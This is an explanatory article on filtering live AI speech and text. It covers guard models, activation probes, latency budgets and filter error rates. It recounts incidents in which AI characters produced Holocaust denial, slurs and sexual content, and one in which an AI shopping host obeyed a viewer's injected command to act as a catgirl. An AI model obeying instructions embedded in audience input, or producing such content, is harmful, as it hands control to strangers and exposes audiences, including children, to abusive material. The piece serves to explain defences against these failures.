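# Real-time filtering of live AI speech and text, and what it misses

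## What does it mean to filter a live AI's output?

A live AI is an AI system whose unscripted words reach people as it produces them, with no human review first. Examples include chatbots that type out their answers on screen, voice agents on telephone lines, talking toys, video game characters and AI personalities that broadcast on streaming platforms. Companies often add a filter, a second piece of software that checks what people send in or what the AI puts out and stops material that breaks a content policy. Website moderators have done similar work for decades, but a filter for live AI has a few seconds at most and often has to check unfinished sentences.

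### Writing one token at a time

Nearly all of these products use a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text how to continue a passage. It writes in tokens, which can be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that 100 tokens come to roughly 75 words in English.

At each step, the model takes in the user's prompt and everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A 300-word reply takes about 400 rounds. A filter that runs before the last round can read only part of the reply, because the rest does not exist yet.

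A service can wait until the model finishes generating a reply and then send it all at once, which is the default when a developer calls OpenAI's models. The user sees a blank screen in the meantime. Streaming avoids this wait by delivering the output piece by piece as the model generates it. OpenAI's *Streaming API responses* warns that streaming makes moderation more difficult because partial text may be harder to evaluate. For example, "You can kill it by" could begin advice on closing a frozen computer program or something much more harmful. OpenAI can return moderation scores with a generated reply, but if the developer streams the reply, the scores arrive only once the full text is available. A developer who relied on the scores alone would learn of a problem after the user had read it.

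### Guard models, and where a check can sit

A guard model is a separate classifier that judges whether a prompt or an output breaks a content policy. Most recent ones are language models, usually fairly small, that a developer has retrained for this job. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical family, which the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba built in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Its policy covers eight kinds of harmful content, including violence, sexual content, self-harm, personal information and copyright violation. A ninth category, for prompts only, covers attempts to override the model's instructions. The team trained the version that reads complete texts on more than 1.19 million labelled examples. This version outputs a category and one of three labels, "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", and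 each operator chooses how to treat the controversial cases.

The guard model supplies only the label, and other software acts on it. Often that software replaces the reply with a stock refusal such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with that", as in the example pipeline in *SoK*, a survey of these defences (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025). The survey sorts checks by whether they happen before the model processes a prompt, during processing, or after the model has produced text.

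A guard that checks the prompt can read the whole text, since the user has already sent it. Blocking a prompt also saves the computation needed to generate a reply. But the guard has to predict what the model would have written, and a model may well give a harmless answer to an alarming question. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* found that public test sets are less consistent with one another on prompts than on replies. The team suspects that some of the people who compiled them allowed borderline prompts, trusting the model to answer well, while others preferred to block any risky prompt.

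An output filter checks the words the audience would receive, so it can catch harmful content that nobody asked for. When text is streamed, the filter must check it in fragments. Developers have built guard models, called streaming guards, to judge unfinished output.

The remaining place for a filter is inside the generating model. While it processes text, a language model computes a long list of numbers for every token, called hidden states or activations, which carry information about what the text means. A small classifier called a probe can read them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products, averages the result over all the tokens and raises a flag if the score passes a threshold. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that running the probe is the only extra work, because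 the model has to compute its activations anyway. Their employer, Google DeepMind, now uses probes to detect misuse in public versions of its Gemini models. They studied probes that read the activations for the user's prompt, but a probe can also read the activations for the reply as the model generates it. The probe in the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a security lab at the Chinese company Ant Group, updates its scores at every token for the intent of the user's query, the safety of the reply and the risk that the reply contains invented facts.

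Probes require access to the model's internals, which a toy maker that rents a model over the internet generally doesn't have. It can still use a guard model to check prompts and outputs, whatever system it rents. Some other defences change the text instead of judging it. They rewrite the user's prompt before the model processes it, steer the choice of tokens, or have a second model revise the reply. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives these defences separate categories in a longer list.

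All of these differ from in-model alignment, which means training the generating model to avoid harmful output, for instance by having people rate its replies and rewarding the ones they prefer. Such training needs no second system and adds no delay, but Kramár and colleagues consider current methods too fragile to be a sufficient defence. Developers therefore tend to use both. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes training as a first layer of defence and classifiers as a second that catches some of what the first lets through.

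### Why live output is a special case

A moderator can hold a bad post for review or delete it an hour later, before most of its potential readers have seen it. A spoken sentence can't be withdrawn once the listener has heard it. A service can at least remove text from a chat window, though the user may already have read it or taken a screenshot. On a public broadcast, viewers record short clips and repost them elsewhere, and the broadcaster can't control those copies.

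An operator can respond to this by holding each piece of output until the filter has passed it, which adds delay, or by delivering output immediately and stopping it when the filter flags a problem, which lets some harmful output through. How serious these drawbacks are depends on the setting.

Streaming chat normally has one reader, who will tolerate a short pause before the first words appear and often reads more slowly than the model writes. This gives a filter some time to check the text. People who provoke a chatbot mostly want either the forbidden material itself or a screenshot to post.

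A voice agent also talks to one person at a time, but silence on a telephone line soon sounds like a dropped call, so there is far less time to check what the agent says. Most callers want to move an appointment or query a bill and have little reason to provoke anyone. Moderation tools are also less suited to speech than to text. OpenAI's standard moderation model for developers classifies text and images but not audio, so a voice service that uses it has to send it text.

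Game characters answer a single player or a small group at conversational speed, and some players enjoy getting them to say something outrageous. AI toys use technology similar to ChatGPT's, and their makers market them to young children, according to CBS News' *Some AI toys may not be safe for kids*. A small child seldom tries to defeat a filter but may well talk to a toy for a long time. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven chatbot toys in 2026, and the filters on two of them became less reliable as the conversations continued, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

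AI livestreamers have the largest audiences, and those audiences have the strongest motive to provoke them. The best known is probably Neuro-sama, an animated character who has been broadcasting since December 2022. Viewers type messages into a public chat, the AI replies aloud, and anyone who gets it to say something scandalous has an immediate audience. A human streamer called N3on played on this in September 2026 when he announced a round-the-clock AI version of himself and asked his followers "don't make me do anything that can jail me". *N3on Launches 24/7 AI-Generated Stream of Himself* (Ocho, 2026) reports that he later said on a stream that it was not AI, so it is unclear how much of it was live AI. Livestreamers are in one respect easier to filter than voice agents, because viewers cannot easily tell when a broadcast is running a little late, and an operator can use that delay to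 check the output.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter can miss something harmful or block something harmless, and researchers use four numbers to describe how often it does each. In this invented example, an AI character makes 100 utterances, 10 of them harmful, and the filter sorts them as follows.

| | Filter flags it | Filter passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
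| Harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall is the share of harmful outputs that the filter catches, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, here 8 of 17, or only 47%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would be. For this filter it is 59%.

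Precision and F1 depend heavily on how common harm is. On a service where one utterance in a thousand is harmful, the same filter would catch 80 of the 100 harmful utterances in every 100,000 and wrongly flag 9,990 of the other 99,900. Its recall and false positive rate would stay the same, but its precision would drop below 1%. A test set with a large share of harmful examples will therefore make a filter's flags look far more trustworthy than they would be in ordinary use.

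When text is streamed, the filter may check one reply many times. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on checking text sentence by sentence, uses a "streaming false positive rate" that counts a safe reply as wrongly flagged if the filter flags it at any point. Small error rates can add up under this rule. If each of 20 checks had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of safe replies would be flagged. Real checks re-read much of the same text, so their errors tend to cluster and the total should be lower.

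These scores are hard to interpret without knowing who decided what counts as harmful. The largest Qwen3Guard model scores an F1 of 91.4 on Aegis, a public set of prompts, when testers count its "controversial" labels as unsafe, and 76.0 when they count them as safe. On another set, which OpenAI compiled, it scores 68.8 when those labels count as unsafe and 81.3 when they count as safe. The better setting differs because the people who labelled the two sets drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places.

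### One reply, from prompt to audience

An AI livestreamer might use a text-first voice system, in which a language model writes text and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. A viewer types a question into the chat.

1. The question arrives, and a guard model can judge it as a complete text. In the workflow that Qwen recommends for its streaming guard, the software sends the question to the guard and to the generating model simultaneously, then uses the guard's label to decide whether the exchange may go on.

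2. The generating model processes the question. A probe can read its activations at this stage, before the model has written a word.

3. The model writes its reply. Qwen's streaming guard receives each token as soon as it exists and labels it, and a probe can keep scoring the activations in parallel. Either one can halt the reply in the middle of a sentence.

4. The software collects the tokens into sentences. In the design by Yu and colleagues, a buffer hides each new sentence while the guard evaluates everything up to that point, and the model uses the time to write the next one. The audience waits for the first sentence to clear, and if the guard keeps pace, later checks cause no further pauses.

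5. The synthesiser turns the approved sentence into sound. A check on the audio itself could act on the result, provided the operator has a classifier that accepts audio.

6. The sound goes out to the viewers. If the operator runs the broadcast on a short delay, somebody or something can still cut the feed before they hear the sentence. After that the operator can mute the character or delete the recording, but not the clips that viewers have already saved.

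## What has gone wrong in front of live audiences?

Since late 2022, several AI characters have said hateful, sexual or absurd things to live audiences, and some of their operators have publicly explained what happened. Reporters pick up these cases because they are embarrassing or funny, so entertainment is overrepresented in the public record. When a voice agent insults a caller, only one person hears it, and there is seldom a public recording. The public cases are therefore evidence of some ways filters fail, but not of how often they fail.

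Some causes are much better established than others. Twitch, the livestreaming platform that took action against three of the shows below, did not publish detailed reasons, and other operators announced a fix without describing the fault.

| Case | Date | Likely cause | Basis for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuro-sama | December 2022 | The filter did not cover the topic | Inferred from what the creator changed |
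| "Nothing, Forever" | February 2023 | No working filter, exposed by a switch to a weaker model | The creators' statements |
| ai_sponge | March 2023 | The show acted on viewers' unrestricted suggestions | Inferred from its design |
| Darth Vader in Fortnite | May 2025 | The safeguards did not cover some replies | Inferred from the operator's fixes |
| Chinese shopping host | June 2025 | The host obeyed a viewer's comment | Visible in the broadcast |
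| Kumma, a toy bear | November 2025 | Safeguards weakened in long conversations | A consumer group's tests |
| Muziyan's reply system | August 2026 | Unclear | The company blamed its AI system |
| Tilly Norwood | September 2026 | Unknown | None |

### Subjects the filter did not cover

A programmer who goes by Vedal built Neuro-sama in 2018 to play the rhythm game osu!. On 19 December 2022 he relaunched it on Twitch as a talking character that used a large language model. He filtered the character's speech at the time, but would not tell reporters much about how the system worked.

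Nine days later a viewer asked about the Holocaust, and Neuro-sama replied, "I'm not sure if I believe it." The clip spread widely. Kotaku's *AI-Controlled VTuber Streams Games On Twitch, Denies Holocaust* (2023) reports that the character also said women's rights did not exist, and suggested throwing a fat person onto the tracks to solve the trolley problem, an ethics puzzle. Long stretches without controversy often separated these remarks.

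Accounts differ on who raised the Holocaust. Stealth Optional reports that Neuro-sama asked viewers whether they had heard of it, then added, "I don't think it happened." Kotaku and Morrissy's *AI VTuber Neuro-sama Banned From Twitch After Holocaust Denial Comment* both report that the remark was an answer to a question, and Morrissy dates it to 28 December. Their version is better supported, although the two are not fully independent because Morrissy lists Kotaku as a source.

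If it is right, the remark was hard for a simple filter to catch. "I'm not sure if I believe it" contains no slur, mentions no group of people, and would be harmless as an answer to a question about ghosts. It amounts to Holocaust denial only when read with the viewer's question. A list of banned words would miss it, and so might a guard model that received only the reply.

Vedal explained that the character "tries to make witty and comical remarks about whatever is said in chat". He told Kotaku in early January 2023 that he had strengthened the filters and that Neuro-sama would no longer talk about the Holocaust at all. He was also selecting training data by hand to reduce bias, and a team now moderated the chat and checked everything the character said. Only the first of these changes was to the output filter. Selecting the data is a form of in-model alignment, and moderating the chat removes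 some provocations before the model can answer them. Vedal did not say whether the team could stop a sentence before viewers heard it.

His description of the new filter is also the main evidence that the old one had not covered the topic. Blocking a whole subject prevents even a decent answer to a sincere question, but that may be acceptable for a comedy stream.

After all of this, on 11 January 2023, Twitch suspended the channel for two weeks for "hateful conduct". Vedal told fans that he was "not sure why" and would appeal to find out more, according to Kotaku Australia (2023). Twitch's rules on hateful conduct prohibit denying a genocide, as Morrissy points out, and much of the coverage assumed that the Holocaust remark was the reason. That is plausible but unconfirmed. If so, Twitch punished a two-week-old remark that Vedal believed he had already dealt with. Neuro-sama may instead have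 said something newer that got past the improved filters, which would reflect worse on those filters. The reason was still unclear when the channel came back on 25 January, according to Automaton's *AI VTuber Neuro-sama is back from its Twitch ban*.

Vedal said he would use the suspension to work on upgrades. When the current filter blocks something, the character says "filtered" instead. Since the ban, the channel has become one of the most subscribed on Twitch.

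Epic Games, which makes the online game Fortnite, had far more resources and had prepared for trouble, but it still had to fix its AI Darth Vader on launch day. It added the character on 16 May 2025, and players could recruit him to their squad and talk to him aloud. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model generated his replies, and speech synthesis software read them in the voice of James Earl Jones, who had voiced Vader and died in 2024.

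Epic told Game File, in *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*, that its team had built "system instructions and filters" to prevent harmful replies. System instructions are directions that an operator puts before every conversation to shape what the model writes. Someone who examined the game's code found prohibitions on romantic and sexual language, politics, negative talk about body image, human trafficking and child exploitation, among other subjects. The feature was off by default for children, and Disney, which owns the character, said that players under 13 would need a parent's permission. The age was higher in some countries.

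Players immediately began testing what Vader could be made to say. One swore at Vader, who swore back. In another clip, Vader appeared to use an anti-gay slur. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) describes further clips in which he made offensive remarks about LGBTQ+ people and talked about pornography.

Epic responded to some of these clips individually. It fixed the swearing within 30 minutes of it happening in the game, according to a company statement in GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*. As for the apparent slur, Epic said that Vader had been replying to a player's prompt about "carcinogens" and that it had changed the system so that he should not respond that way again. Epic seems to have meant that the word was innocent in context, perhaps because it has a second meaning, but it didn't say so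 explicitly. Viewers of a ten-second clip don't get that context, so a filter that correctly judges a reply harmless in its conversation may still let through something that looks terrible in a clip.

Epic also had Vader leave the squad if a player kept trying to make him break the rules, and that player could not recruit him again during the session. This limits how many attempts one person can make, but it does much less about a large crowd making a few attempts each, which is roughly what happened on the first day.

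Epic did not publish what its fixes changed, so outsiders can only infer what the original gap was. The repair took half an hour, which suggests it was narrow, such as a new instruction or an extra blocked phrase. Narrow repairs work well against an exact repeat of the same failure, but the next player will probably try something different.

In one clip that Game File describes, Vader was standing near an officially licensed Jeep in the game. When the player agreed that the Jeep was uninspiring, Vader replied that he saw "little purpose in it". The remark isn't offensive, so a content filter has no reason to stop it, but an advertiser might well want it stopped.

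Epic kept pursuing the idea. AInauten's *Fortnite developers can make AI characters now* reports that in 2026 the company gave people who build their own games inside Fortnite a "conversations" tool for creating talking AI characters. A filter for such a tool has to handle characters that Epic did not write as well as unpredictable players.

The meaning of a written exchange in China in August 2026 depended on context, much as Neuro-sama's remark did. The make-up brand Muziyan (木子言) used an AI system to answer comments under its shop's social media posts. It is unclear what screening the system had. Under one post, a commenter wrote sarcastically that they would buy the product if male employees tried it like this too. The shop's account replied that it looked forward to the commenter trying it together with the male employees and coming back to share the experience. Many readers took this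 as sexual innuendo that disrespected women, and called for a boycott.

The brand apologised on 6 August and said an internal check had traced the reply to abnormal output from its automatic AI system, according to 后浪视频's *木子言道歉称不当回复是AI系统异常* (2026), a short Chinese news item. Taken word by word, the reply reads as friendly customer service, so an automated system could plausibly have produced it and a filter could have passed it. But the company has an obvious reason to blame a software fault rather than an employee's joke, and nobody outside it has confirmed the explanation.

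### No working filter, and a substitute model

The best-explained failure, and the one in which nobody provoked the AI, happened on "Nothing, Forever", an endless parody of the American sitcom *Seinfeld*. The show began on Twitch on 14 December 2022 and attracted thousands of viewers early the next year. Its maker, a small company called Mismatch Media, used OpenAI's GPT-3 language model to write the dialogue. Crude 3D characters, including a stand-up comedian called Larry Feinberg, spoke the lines in synthetic voices.

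Late on Sunday 5 February 2023, Larry told his imaginary club audience that he was thinking about doing a bit on how being transgender "is actually a mental illness". He listed two similar ideas about gay and transgender people, said no one was laughing, and ended the set. His question "Anyone have any suggestions?" was part of the generated routine. Mismatch had built a system to let the audience influence the show but had decided not to launch it.

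Twitch suspended the channel for 14 days. One of the creators told fans that the suspension was "due to what Larry Feinberg said tonight during a club bit", according to Vice's *AI-Generated 'Seinfeld' Show 'Nothing Forever' Banned on Twitch After Transphobic Standup Bit* (2023). Leeman notes in *AI-Generated Seinfeld Banned From Twitch After Character Gets Transphobic* that Twitch had not confirmed this. The link between the routine and the suspension is still firmer than the link in Neuro-sama's case, because the suspension followed within hours and the creators themselves named the routine as the cause.

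The show's screening is harder to establish because its creators gave two accounts of it. In the first, Skyler Hartle, one of the two founders, said that GPT-3's main version, Davinci, had begun to fail, which left the show cycling through empty rooms. To stay on air, the team switched to Curie, a less sophisticated version. Hartle said OpenAI's moderation tools had worked with Davinci but "were not successful with Curie".

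The team corrected this later on Monday morning. It said it had "mistakenly believed" that it was using OpenAI's moderation system, and promised to connect the system before going live again. Gizmodo, in *Twitch Kicks AI-Generated Seinfeld Show Off Air After Not-Jerry Makes Transphobic Remark*, took this to mean that the moderation had never been in place. Kotaku printed both explanations a few paragraphs apart in the same article, but many retellings include only the first.

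404 Media's *‘This…Is Horrible’: AI Seinfeld Fans Say It's Jumped the Shark*, an interview with the founders from later in 2023, gives a third version. It describes a fallback system "that didn't have content moderation", which could mean that the main system did. However, that wording is the reporter's, and Hartle linked the moderation failure to Davinci, the main model, in an email to The Guardian. The correction deserves the most weight because the team made it after investigating, and it reflects worse on them than the original story.

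The mistake was easy to make. Hartle had described OpenAI's moderation as "built-in", but it was a separate tool, and developers had to send each piece of text to it. If they didn't, GPT-3 would still produce dialogue as before. From outside, a disconnected filter looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong, until the model writes something bad or someone deliberately enters a line the filter should block.

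If the correction is accurate, "Nothing, Forever" ran day and night for nearly eight weeks without the protection its makers thought it had. The dialogue presumably stayed acceptable because of Davinci itself, Mismatch's instructions to it, and some luck. Replacing Davinci with Curie then removed the only safeguard. So the switch probably did contribute, as Hartle first said, but that first account misleadingly implies that OpenAI's classifier checked Larry's routine and passed it. There is no good evidence that it did.

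The makers promised not to use Curie again. Hartle told Peters, in *The AI-powered Seinfeld spoof is set to return to Twitch*, that they had connected OpenAI's moderation tool and tested it for harmful lines that it failed to flag. They were also working on a second check, in which a language model would answer a series of questions about the dialogue. A separate group within the company would think about safety. Hartle said the tests looked "really good", but would not guarantee that the problem was solved, because there was "an inherent uncertainty" in generative AI.

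The show returned on 8 March 2023 with new characters and no stand-up routine. Brian Habersberger, the other founder, later told 404 Media that he could not say why they had changed the cast, so it is unclear whether the ban was the reason. Many fans disliked the result, and by the time of that interview the audience had fallen to between 30 and 70 people at a time.

### Taking instructions from the audience

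Hartle also hoped to introduce the unused audience system when the show came back, so that fans could "safely interact" with it. Peters was sceptical and brought up Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter and posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages there in March 2016. *AI-Powered VTuber and Virtual Streamer Made Toxic Remarks on Twitch*, in the AI Incident Database, lists Tay as a similar case to Neuro-sama.

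The show ai_sponge, a parody of the children's cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, started on Twitch on 5 March 2023. It turned viewers' suggestions from a chat server into conversations between the characters. The suggestions were unrestricted, the anonymous owner had no control over the dialogue, and there is no sign of any effective screening. The characters talked repeatedly about sex and drug misuse, and Twitch took the channel down within 48 hours for breaking its terms of service. The show returned and expanded to YouTube, but both platforms eventually removed the original channels. The owner never published an account of the cause, but it was probably the unrestricted suggestions from strangers.

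AI shopping hosts in China are a stranger case, because they are supposed to talk about products and little else. Companies use them on sites such as Taobao to sell goods around the clock. An animated double of a salesperson reads a sales script aloud, greets people who join the stream and answers their typed questions. Older hosts could reply only with prepared answers, but newer ones use large language models to write replies on the spot, so text typed by any viewer becomes part of the model's input.

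In June 2025, viewers took advantage of this on several streams. A host selling spa packages read out a comment, worded as a developer's command, telling it that it was a catgirl and should meow 100 times. It meowed for 46 seconds, then went straight back to its script, according to *Chinese Livestreaming 'Virtual Human' Salespeople Are Outselling Their Human Counterparts*, an article by 404 Media. The article calls this prompt injection, which means hiding a command in material that the system should treat only as information. A language model receives its operator's instructions and a viewer's comment as one run of text, so it can mistake the comment for an instruction.

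The operator has not publicly explained what screening the host had or what changed afterwards. An ordinary content filter on the output would probably not have helped, since meowing is neither hateful nor sexual. It could have helped to check the incoming comment for commands as well as harmful subjects, or to restrict the host to talking about the shop.

During those 46 seconds, either nobody was watching the stream for the company or nobody could interrupt it. This is probably because these hosts save money by running unattended. Brother, which uses one to sell printers, boasts of checking each morning how much it sold while the staff were asleep. If a host can be made to meow, it might also be made to promise a discount, and no one would notice until the orders arrived.

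In another failure that breaks no content policy, Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress", switched to Chinese during a live appearance on Piers Morgan's talk show in September 2026. *AI World Takeover Hits Snag As Fake Actress Glitches* (Weiss, 2026), a mocking article on the conservative site RedState, treats the switch as a glitch. It is not known what screening the character had, and no explanation for the switch has been confirmed. The cause could have been the language model, the speech software or the way the producers ran the segment. A safety filter might have passed the Chinese sentences even though most of the audience could not understand them.

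### Long conversations

AI toys have the smallest and most vulnerable audiences of any system here. The best known case comes from toy tests that the US PIRG Education Fund published in November 2025. The worst results came from Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by FoloToy, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o model at the time. Kumma had some safeguards, and they often worked in short exchanges. In longer ones, it told the testers where to find knives and matches, explained how to light a match and discussed sexual practices in detail.

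Adults ran the test and raised some of the subjects themselves, so it does not show what a typical child would hear. But once the conversation turned to sex, the bear introduced further sexual topics that nobody had asked about.

FoloToy stopped selling its products and announced a safety audit, and OpenAI suspended the company's access to its models for breaking its policies. FoloToy resumed selling the bear before the end of the month, saying it had strengthened the safeguards. The problem extended beyond FoloToy, as two of the toys in the group's 2026 tests had the same weakness.

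These tests measured what the toys said, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the model's training, the maker's instructions or a separate filter failed first. Any of the three could plausibly fail. After an hour of conversation, the maker's opening instructions are a small part of the text the model is continuing. A filter that checks each exchange separately can miss a conversation that drifts a long way in small steps, because no single reply looks very different from the one before. A filter that checks the whole history could detect the drift, but it has to process more text each time the child speaks.

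Conversation length also affects what tests find. If a company asks its toy a list of alarming questions, each in a new conversation, the toy may refuse nearly all of them. The company would have to keep talking to the toy for as long as a bored child does to discover what PIRG found.

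## How much time does a filter have?

The time available to a filter is the delay the audience will tolerate minus the time the rest of the system takes. This can be well under a second in conversation and half a minute in a broadcast.

### Gaps in conversation

People leave very short gaps between turns in conversation. In a 2009 study, Stivers and colleagues filmed conversations in ten languages and timed the answers to yes-or-no questions. The average gap was 208 milliseconds (ms), about a fifth of a second, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, an overview of the field. Averages for individual languages ranged from 7 ms for Japanese to 469 ms for Danish.

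Other studies give somewhat different figures. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) lists average gaps for English from 236 to 480 ms, which vary partly because researchers used different methods. These averages count overlaps between speakers as negative gaps, which lowers them. *Human turn-taking development* reports that a newer analysis of 24 languages found an average of 59 ms.

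A gap of 200 ms is close to the limit of human reaction time. People need more than 600 ms to find a word and prepare to say it, so they must start planning a reply while the other person is still talking, as *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* explains. However, many of the quickest turns are only signals of attention, such as "uh-huh", or open with a filler word, as *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences* points out, and a considered answer often takes longer.

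An AI system that had to reply within 200 ms would have almost no time for a filter, but people accept longer waits from machines. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had volunteers talk to nine virtual reality characters that replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Longer delays made the characters seem less responsive and pleasant to talk to, especially beyond 4 seconds. A thinking gesture with a spoken filler such as "Hmm, let's see..." made the wait feel shorter, but a loading icon with a sound made no significant difference.

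A spoken filler could also give a filter more time. The operator can approve a few stock phrases in advance, and the system can say one while the guard checks the first real sentence.

Four seconds is probably a generous limit for a telephone call, since these volunteers wore headsets and could see the character waiting. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, counts a reply as late after 2.75 seconds, or after 4 seconds if the agent has to use a tool such as a booking system.

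### How long voice agents already take

The other parts of a voice agent use up much of this time. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) had a program play recorded lines to three agents that negotiate freight prices, and timed how long the listener waited for each answer. Two were text-first voice systems built with the software packages Pipecat and LiveKit. The third used GPT-Live, OpenAI's speech-to-speech model, which takes in and produces audio directly.

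Three papers on new voice systems give further timings. *TASTE2* (2026) reports a March 2026 test of ChatGPT's voice mode through its mobile app, while *VISAGENT* (2026) and *Voice-Light* (2026) give figures for the systems they introduce.

| System | Typical wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| LiveKit agent | 3.09 s | Popoca Moran and colleagues |
| Pipecat agent | 2.62 s | Popoca Moran and colleagues |
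| GPT-Live agent | 2.44 s | Popoca Moran and colleagues |
| ChatGPT Voice | 1.37 s | *TASTE2* |
| VISAGENT | 1.05 s | *VISAGENT* |
| Voice-Light | 0.76 s | *Voice-Light* |

These figures are not fully comparable. The negotiating agents often had to call a tool mid-answer, which added about a second. Voice-Light's figure is low partly because it excludes the time the first sound took to travel from the server to the listener.

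The measured delay depends heavily on which clock is used. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that the agent starts its reply 0.8 seconds after the user finishes a turn. Listeners in the negotiation test waited three times as long. Popoca Moran and colleagues found that the model did take about 0.8 seconds by its own timestamps. Most of the remaining wait was spent while the sound travelled through the network and OpenAI's service.

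Much of the wait in a turn-based system comes from making sure the user has stopped talking. VISAGENT waits for 0.8 seconds of silence, which is most of its 1.05-second total. A guard model could check the user's words during that silence without adding delay, as long as the transcript was ready.

Under the 4-second limit, the negotiating agents left 0.9 to 1.6 seconds for a filter in a typical answer. In the slowest 5% of answers they left no time, because the listener had already waited more than 4.5 seconds. Even a fast filter would delay those answers further.

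### Broadcasts can run late

Radio and television stations have long dealt with this problem by broadcasting live programmes a few seconds late. If a guest swears, someone in the studio has time to remove the word before it airs. WKAP, a radio station in Allentown, Pennsylvania, introduced a broadcast delay for a phone-in show in 1952. It recorded the show on tape and played it back from a second head, placed far enough along the tape to delay the sound by six seconds.

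Digital versions, which appeared in 1977, keep the most recent seconds of sound in memory. When the operator presses a "dump" button, the machine discards everything in memory and jumps to the present. It then slightly lengthens the pauses in people's speech until the full delay has built up again, which takes a minute or so. Until then the station has less protection against a second outburst. The traditional delay is about seven seconds, though modern software often uses 30.

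A station needs several seconds because a person has to hear the word, judge it and press the button. An automatic filter can be much faster, but an AI livestreamer's operator could still use the extra seconds to run a slower, more accurate guard.

Viewers of online video are used to some lag. *Live, But Not Quite* (Pachamanov, 2026) reports that streamed live sport often arrives tens of seconds late. A filter can't always use that lag, because the operator may be unable to stop video already sent to a streaming platform. The operator has to add a separate delay before sending the video. The main drawback is that viewers who type messages to the character wait longer for each reply.

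### Three ways to schedule the checks

The delay a filter adds depends on its speed and on when it runs. Yu and colleagues check text one sentence at a time and compare three schedules for doing so. Under all three, the software holds text until the guard has approved it.

- **Check at the end.** The model writes the whole reply, and the guard checks it once.
- **Pause at each sentence.** The model stops after every sentence and waits for the guard.
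- **Check in parallel.** The guard checks each sentence while the model writes the next one.

Let N be the number of tokens in the reply, M the number of sentences, D the time the guard takes for one check, and v the number of tokens the model writes per second. The total time for each schedule is then:

- Check at the end: N/v + D
- Pause at each sentence: N/v + M × D
- Check in parallel: N/v + (M − 1) × max(0, D − N/(M × v)) + D

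The team's guard model, SentGuard, took 36 ms per check. The average reply in their test data had 160 tokens, split into 16 "sentences" of about ten tokens, or seven to eight words. The sentences are this short because the software starts a new one after every comma as well as every full stop.

Suppose that the generating model writes 50 tokens a second. It needs 160/50 = 3.2 seconds to write the reply, and the three schedules give these results:

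| Schedule | First sentence released | Whole reply released |
|---|---|---|
| Check at the end | 3.236 s | 3.236 s |
| Pause at each sentence | 0.236 s | 3.776 s |
| Check in parallel | 0.236 s | 3.236 s |

Checking at the end adds only 36 ms to the total, but the user sees nothing for more than three seconds. Pausing to check each sentence gets the first one out after about a quarter of a second, but adds 36 ms for every sentence. Checking in parallel gets the first sentence out early and adds little to the total.

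It works because the model takes 0.2 seconds to write ten tokens, and the guard checks them in 0.036 seconds. Each check finishes well before the next sentence is ready, so the middle term of the formula is zero. Only the last check adds to the total, because the model has finished writing by then.

A faster generating model leaves the guard less time. The guard falls behind once the model can write ten tokens in less than 36 ms, or more than about 278 tokens a second. Even then, the delay grows slowly. At 320 tokens a second, the guard loses about 5 ms on each sentence, and the formula gives a total added delay of about 107 ms (the paper reports 102.5 ms). Pausing at each sentence would add 576 ms at any speed.

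The formula uses averages, but real sentences vary in length. If a model writing 100 tokens a second produces a two-token sentence such as "Well,", the guard has only 20 ms before the next sentence begins. It would start the next check slightly late and probably catch up during the next longer sentence.

Parallel checking also requires more computation, because the guard runs 16 times instead of once. Stopping a harmful reply early saves some computation. In tests on five sets of harmful replies, SentGuard flagged the reply after reading between 5% and 27% of the text on average, which saved the generating model from writing between 64 and 451 tokens per reply. But harmful replies are rare in most products, so these savings would seldom make up for the computation used to check all the harmless ones.

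### Checking every token

Guards that check every token, such as Qwen's, have less time. At 50 tokens a second, a new token arrives every 20 ms. SentGuard, which takes 36 ms, would be too slow, but other guards are faster.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, timed seven versions of their streaming guard, StreamGuard. The smallest, with 0.3 billion parameters, took 2.4 ms per decision, and the largest, with 8 billion, took 9.5 ms. These times matter relative to the speed of the generating model, so the team divided the guard's time per decision by the generator's time per token.

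| Generating model | Time per token | Ratio with smallest guard | Ratio with largest guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 9.8 ms | 0.243 | 0.969 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 99.2 ms | 0.024 | 0.096 |

If the ratio is below 1, the guard finishes its check before the next token is due. The team considers a service that shows tokens to the user immediately and stops when the guard flags one. The flagged token may already be on the screen, but the next one will not appear.

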